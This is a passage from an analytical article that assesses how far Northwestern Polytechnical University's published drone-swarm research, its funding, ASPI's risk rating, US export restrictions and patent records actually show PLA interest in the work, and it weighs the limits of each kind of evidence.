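|---|---|---|---|
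| Zhang and colleagues | Finding and striking targets | Xidian University | Natural science foundation; open fund of a national key laboratory for airborne sensing and data fusion |
| Lian and colleagues | Air combat between groups of aircraft | AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design and Research Institute; China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center | Three grants from the National Natural Science Foundation |
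| HG-MARL | Civilian flying with safe separation | Yan'an University | None on NPU's record |

Funding is a poor guide to the purpose of this research. The air-combat paper lists only grants from China's main civilian funder of basic science. HG-STR's laboratory funding is a more specific clue, because Chinese key laboratories generally use open funds to support outside researchers on subjects of interest to the lab. But it doesn't show that the PLA asked for the algorithm.

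Xie Feng, one of Lian's co-authors, lists both NPU and the Chengdu institute, which also worked with the researchers who tried language models on military drones. Zhou Pan lists both NPU and the aerodynamics centre. The two may be employees studying at the university or researchers with joint posts. Either way, people with ties to the defence industry helped develop the method, which gives it a shorter route to aircraft designers than most academic work has.

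The research draws on work from several fields. Zhang and colleagues cite a paper on dividing farm work among drones and the 2020 paper that introduced the heterogeneous graph transformer, the kind of network they adapt. Its inventors tested it on a very large graph of academic papers, authors and journals. Lian and colleagues cite the AlphaDogfight trials, an American military competition for AI pilots.

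HG-STR's general approach is neither unique to NPU nor inherently military, and similar work is under way elsewhere in China. *A Spatiotemporal Graph Reasoning Approach for Pursuit-Evasion Game With Communication Limits*, by Yang, Du and colleagues at Beihang University, another of the Seven Sons, describes drones that surround a faster target while buildings block their signals. *Breaking the Pre-Planning Barrier* (2025) uses the same kind of graph to coordinate data-collecting drones with the drones that recharge them, and reports 30% better coverage in simulation.

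The military part of HG-STR is the problem it was designed to solve. IBTimes UK reports that each drone's entry in the graph includes its remaining ammunition, and each target's entry includes the damage still needed to destroy it. If battery charge replaced ammunition and search time replaced damage, much of the software would be usable for rescue work, though the drones would need retraining with a new reward.

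Mistakes would also do far more harm in a strike. A rescue drone that acts on outdated memory wastes a flight over an empty field, while an armed drone could hit the wrong vehicle. A person can approve each strike only while the link to the operator works. A drone that has lost contact must either hold its fire or attack without approval, and the abstract doesn't specify which HG-STR's drones would do.

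## How Western analysts read the research as evidence of PLA interest

When Western writers cite NPU's swarm papers as a sign that the PLA is interested in AI-driven warfare, they often run together five different claims:

- NPU does defence work.
- Its swarm papers study military problems.
- The PLA or the defence industry requests the work or pays for it.
- The PLA buys the results.
- PLA units use them.

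Extensive defence work at a university does not establish that the military funds its swarm research, which may rely on civilian grants. Even when an army does pay for an algorithm, it may never use it.

The papers show that NPU studies military problems. The simulated drones in HG-STR carry ammunition, and the aircraft in Lian's paper fight other aircraft. Analysts' other claims need evidence from outside the papers.

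### The Australian rating

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, runs the China Defence Universities Tracker, a database of more than 180 Chinese institutions. It rates nearly all of them as low, medium, high or very high risk. According to ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025), the rating reflects how close an institution is to China's military and security agencies. Analysts count its defence laboratories and defence research topics, and consider its partnerships with arms makers, the agency that supervises it and any known espionage or misconduct.

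ASPI gave NPU its top rating, "very high risk", when it launched the tracker in 2019, according to The Canberra Times' *ANU linked to very high risk Chinese universities*. It based the rating on NPU's top-secret security credentials, its involvement in defence research and its place under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

ASPI has since revised its ratings and put most profiles behind a paywall. NPU's is not among the three free profiles named on ASPI's *Help & Support* page, but a lower rating would be surprising. *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, published on the institute's commentary site, The Strategist, says the revision reflected a higher risk because dozens of leading universities had deepened their research partnerships with state arms makers. ASPI's public table also still rates the Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, "very high".

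ASPI updated NPU's profile in October 2026 with entries on the university's collaborations with Iran and its links with Pakistan. In November it added NPU's Computer Vision and Image Processing Laboratory to its list of major defence laboratories. Computer vision is relevant to swarms because a drone has to recognise what its camera picks up, but ASPI's release notes give only the laboratory's name and don't connect it to drones.

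All this is good evidence that NPU does defence work, but ASPI's rating would probably be the same if NPU had never published on swarms, and ASPI doesn't claim otherwise. It calls the tracker a decision aid, not a blacklist, and accepts that a small college planning a summer language course has less to worry about than a large research university.

The US government has a stake in the subject, and its State Department paid for some of the original research by helping to fund the 2019 launch. This is only a weak reason to doubt NPU's rating, because the university itself advertises its service to national defence.

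### The American export restrictions

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports to NPU through its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send specified items to organisations on the list, according to BIS's *Entity List*. NPU's entry also covers three other English versions of its name, according to the University of Georgia's *Export Control* page.

NPU was already on the list when the department tightened the terms for it and eleven other Chinese organisations, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2016), the US government's official journal. The rule extended the licence requirement to "EAR99" items, fairly ordinary goods that fall under US export rules but aren't on the list of controlled technologies. American companies can usually ship these goods abroad without a licence, but after the change they needed one to send them to NPU.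 The university was still on the list in January 2022, according to Iowa State University's *Universities on Lists of Parties of Concern* (2022).

The restrictions show that the US government considers NPU a serious export risk. But the 2016 rule came six years before the four-aircraft formation flight and ten years before HG-STR, so it can't be a response to either.

The 2016 rule that singled out the university also covered eleven other organisations. One of them, the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, appears among the air-combat paper's affiliations, so two organisations covered by the rule were working together on air combat by 2025. This is a more specific defence connection than a university-wide rating can show, though it doesn't show who wanted the work.

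### Who asks for swarm research and who pays

The best direct evidence that the Chinese military pays universities for swarm research dates from August 2016, when the Central Military Commission's equipment department issued guidelines for early-stage research funding. The topics included self-organising radio networks for "bee swarm" drones, ways for the drones to work out their positions, and protection against jamming. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the PLA, collected this evidence in China Brief's *Swarms at War* (2017).

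Kania also found that a national fund for defence laboratories committed money to several related projects in 2017. One used deep learning to plan tasks for unmanned swarms. Beihang University had a project on managing advanced drones alongside crewed aircraft, and Harbin Engineering University had one on unmanned vehicles at sea. Both universities belong to the Seven Sons, so defence money for this kind of work was going to NPU's closest peers.

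None of the funded projects Kania describes is NPU's. The university appears only in a separate list of seven organisations that seemed to be working on swarms, which she compiled from patents and presented as illustrative. Her article therefore supports the claims that the PLA funds swarm research and that NPU conducts it, but it doesn't connect the two.

HG-STR's laboratory grant is the closest thing to a connection. It resembles the funding Kania describes but may not have come from the PLA.

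Patents give a rough idea of how prominent NPU is in the field. In 2023, the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a think tank affiliated with the US Air Force, surveyed Chinese swarm patents and found 371 records that met its criteria. Five applicants had ten or more applications each. NPU was not among them, so it had at most nine, or about 2.4% of the total. But among the inventions for tracking targets, only NPU's introduced a new machine-learning method.

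That is a real distinction, though in a small category. The institute didn't test whether the inventions work, and a patent office doesn't usually require a flying prototype. The survey also used a single search phrase, so it could easily have missed patents that describe the same technology in other words. For example, neither of the 2022 papers on the formation flight has "swarm" in its title. The survey also couldn't include secret patents. Inventions that the PLA values highly are more likely to be secret, so the public records may omit the most important work.

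The survey is also partly circular, because the institute used ASPI's ratings to help decide which applicants to label "defence-aligned", meaning outside the PLA but with known ties to it or to the defence industry. If ASPI rates NPU as very high risk and the survey then counts NPU's patents as defence-aligned, the two findings are not fully independent evidence.

According to eWeek's *China's Military Labs Build 'Apex Predator' Drones, Robot Packs*, the Wall Street Journal linked the Seven Sons, the group of seven universities that includes NPU, to a surge in military patents during a period when China filed far more swarm patents than the United States. That may well be right for the group, but the 2023 survey suggests that NPU was not one of the biggest filers.

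### What the PLA wants from swarms

The PLA's interest in swarms is much easier to establish than its interest in NPU. In the CNA study, Ditter draws on Chinese military and technical journals, state media and conversations with PLA analysts. His central finding is that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms for a possible invasion or blockade of Taiwan.

The journal articles he describes are specific. In 2020, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology divided an island landing into three phases and assigned swarms tasks in each. During the crossing, the drones would watch the enemy and the sea conditions. During the landing, they would lure the defenders' radars away from the main force, jam them and strike hidden positions. Afterwards, they would clear obstacles ahead of the troops. The researchers acknowledged that Chinese swarm research was still at the theoretical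 stage.

In July 2021, state television showed an amphibious brigade of the PLA's 73rd Group Army using a swarm of small hovering drones in a landing exercise. The drones scouted the shore before troops attacked. A Chinese military magazine later said that some had carried jammers and others had made suicide attacks. The broadcaster didn't give the number of drones, and footage of drones flying together can't show whether they were coordinating or following routes loaded before take-off. Even so, an exercise by a combat unit is far stronger evidence of military interest than a university paper.

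PLA engineers also run their own simulations. In a 2024 article, a team led by one of them simulated a blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan, using only unmanned aircraft and missiles launched from the mainland. Adding more or better drones didn't necessarily improve the result, because past a certain size and variety, the force could already control the island and the waters around it.

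Ditter doesn't name NPU, but he cites a 2022 article in a Chinese weapons journal that lists the main organisations in swarm research. The article names three, all part of the PLA: the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University, and the Air Force Engineering University. It also lists research institutions in the aviation and shipbuilding industries, a broad group that might include NPU.

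His study has limits too. Journal authors propose many ideas that their armed forces never adopt, and writers who want a bigger programme have a reason to exaggerate the foreign threat. CNA also did the work under a US Navy contract, with American military planners in mind. But the exercise and the PLA engineers' simulations show an interest in swarms even without the more speculative articles.

This weakens the usual use of NPU's papers as evidence of PLA interest. The PLA's own publications and exercises are evidence of whether it cares about intelligentized warfare, and HG-STR adds very little to them. Those sources give only indirect evidence of whether the PLA cares about HG-STR itself, because they describe a general demand that dozens of institutions are trying to meet.

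### Reading the civilian sector for military clues

In *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), Seth Hosford of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, treats civilian drone companies and research institutes as a guide to where the PLA is heading. He argues that there are few plausible civilian buyers for products such as radar-absorbing coatings, 100-kilometre data links and a camera module that its maker advertises for "AI visual strike".

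Inferring PLA interest from the research works well for a stealth coating, because farmers have no reason to hide crop sprayers from radar. It works much less well for coordination software, because rescue teams and delivery companies also need drones that can share out a search or avoid one another. NPU's HG-MARL and HG-STR, for example, have similar designs but different purposes.

Hosford also argues that civilian claims of breakthroughs in swarming lend some credibility to CETC's claim that one person can control 96 drones. That seems too generous, because the claims are all unverified and come from the same industry, where both sides have something to sell. He acknowledges that civilian products are hard to separate from military ones, and he doesn't mention NPU. His article supports the general point that civilian technology can reach the PLA, but it doesn't trace any particular technology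 from a laboratory to a military unit.

### Buying and fielding

The evidence is weakest for the claims that the PLA buys NPU's swarm research and that the PLA uses it. The PLA's purchases of ASN drones don't settle either claim.

State companies also flew large formations well before NPU's test. China Brief reports that CETC flew 67 small fixed-wing drones together in 2016 and 119 in 2017. Ditter also describes a 2020 test in which CETC launched fixed-wing drones from a helicopter and from a vehicle that could carry 48. These counts come from the company and state media. If they are roughly right, the PLA had an experienced industrial supplier five years before NPU and its partners published their four-aircraft flight.

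CETC could still use academic ideas, as large companies often do. A formation of 119 drones may involve much less decision-making than a search with broken radio links. The number of drones in a state television broadcast isn't evidence that CETC used academic work. Evidence of that would have to be something like a contract, a tender, a licensing agreement or an engineer's account of where the software came from.

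Spending estimates don't help much either. A Chinese brokerage that Ditter cites put the PLA's demand for drones at about 6 billion yuan (roughly $840 million) in 2023. It reached that figure by assuming that China spends the same share of its defence budget on drones as the United States does. The result is a guess about the whole market and includes no information about suppliers.

### How much the signs add up to

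The signs make a stronger case together than separately. NPU has top-secret credentials and a declared defence mission. Its researchers study military problems, sometimes with co-authors who have defence ties. The Central Military Commission has asked for swarms that resist jamming, and HG-STR is meant for drones that have lost contact. Ditter reports that Chinese writers on defence against swarms propose jamming the drones' links from as far as 200 kilometres away, so they presumably expect an enemy to try something similar. At least some people in the defence industry are very likely interested in this research.

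The signs of PLA interest overlap. Suppose the odds that the PLA wants a particular NPU algorithm start at 1 to 4, and that each of four signs doubles them: the university's defence ties, the military scenario, the defence co-authors and the PLA's stated goals. If the signs are independent, together they raise the odds 16-fold, to 4 to 1. But a university with close defence ties will naturally have defence co-authors and military scenarios. If those three signs together double the odds only once, all four raise the odds only fourfold, to even. The numbers are invented, but they show how treating overlapping signs as independent can turn "perhaps" into "probably".

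Academics also choose topics that win grants. A researcher with a general method for coordinating drones may add a strike mission, or a disaster-relief one, because reviewers like it. A strike mission is therefore weaker evidence that the PLA ordered the paper. It is still some evidence of military interest, because it attracts money only if someone in the funding system values it. But the air-combat paper's grants were civilian, so that preference may come from the wider research system rather than the armed forces.

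Another objection is that Western universities do the same thing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has paid Carnegie Mellon University and others for work on swarm tactics. The comparison is a good reason not to treat NPU's research as uniquely sinister, but it is a weak reply to the inference that the research reflects PLA interest, since DARPA's funding does show that the American military is interested in swarms. The comparison also shows that a funder's name is much better evidence of military interest than a paper's subject, and most of NPU's swarm papers name either a civilian funder or no funder.

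Chinese analysts read American research in much the same way. Ditter describes a Chinese article that concludes from US Naval Postgraduate School simulations that swarms can attack surface ships. In the simulations, eight drones attacked a destroyer and an average of 2.8 got through. In 2021, a PLA university's journal published a call for faster work on swarms because of the "realistic threat" from American progress. Each side can therefore treat the other's publications as a reason to speed up, which makes reading too much into them more harmful.

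Published papers tend to overstate how ready a method is, because successful simulations are easier to publish than failed flights. They can also understate a country's capabilities, because the most sensitive work stays secret. NPU's top-secret credentials allow it to do research it can't publish, and ASPI reports that some key Chinese government and university web pages disappeared after it cited them in 2019.

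Wu Minwen, a PLA colonel and professor whom Ditter quotes, warns that opponents could decipher the algorithms controlling a swarm, and recommends several layers of encryption. The publication of HG-STR in an open journal is therefore a small clue that the PLA does not regard it as the core of a planned weapon. However, the PLA might let the team publish the general design while keeping the trained software and its settings secret.

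Another problem with counting links is that almost everyone has some. The China Aerospace Studies Institute recorded 713 contacts between Western institutions and Chinese defence laboratories from 2015 to 2025, 204 of them involving American institutions, according to Greene in *US Air Force report reveals Australian universities collaborated with Beijing*. The total includes conferences as well as long-term joint research. One entry is the Australian National University's part in a 2024 conference on autonomous unmanned systems. The Canberra Times had reported that university's links with NPU in 2019. These links don't show that the Australian university works for the PLA. NPU's ties are far closer, but analysts still need to sort them by what was shared.

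Australian universities have defended themselves with a version of this argument. Carolyn Evans, who chairs their national association, accepted that some researchers had been careless but denied that there was a sector-wide problem. The institute disagrees and warns that even harmless-looking contacts give Chinese military laboratories a chance to gather useful knowledge.

The analysts disagree partly about how much proof a decision needs. Australia's foreign minister recently cancelled several research agreements with Chinese universities on security grounds, and an institution's defence ties alone can justify such a precaution. A journalist who writes that the PLA wants HG-STR needs to find out whether the PLA has bought it, but a university deciding whether to share sensitive drone research with NPU does not.
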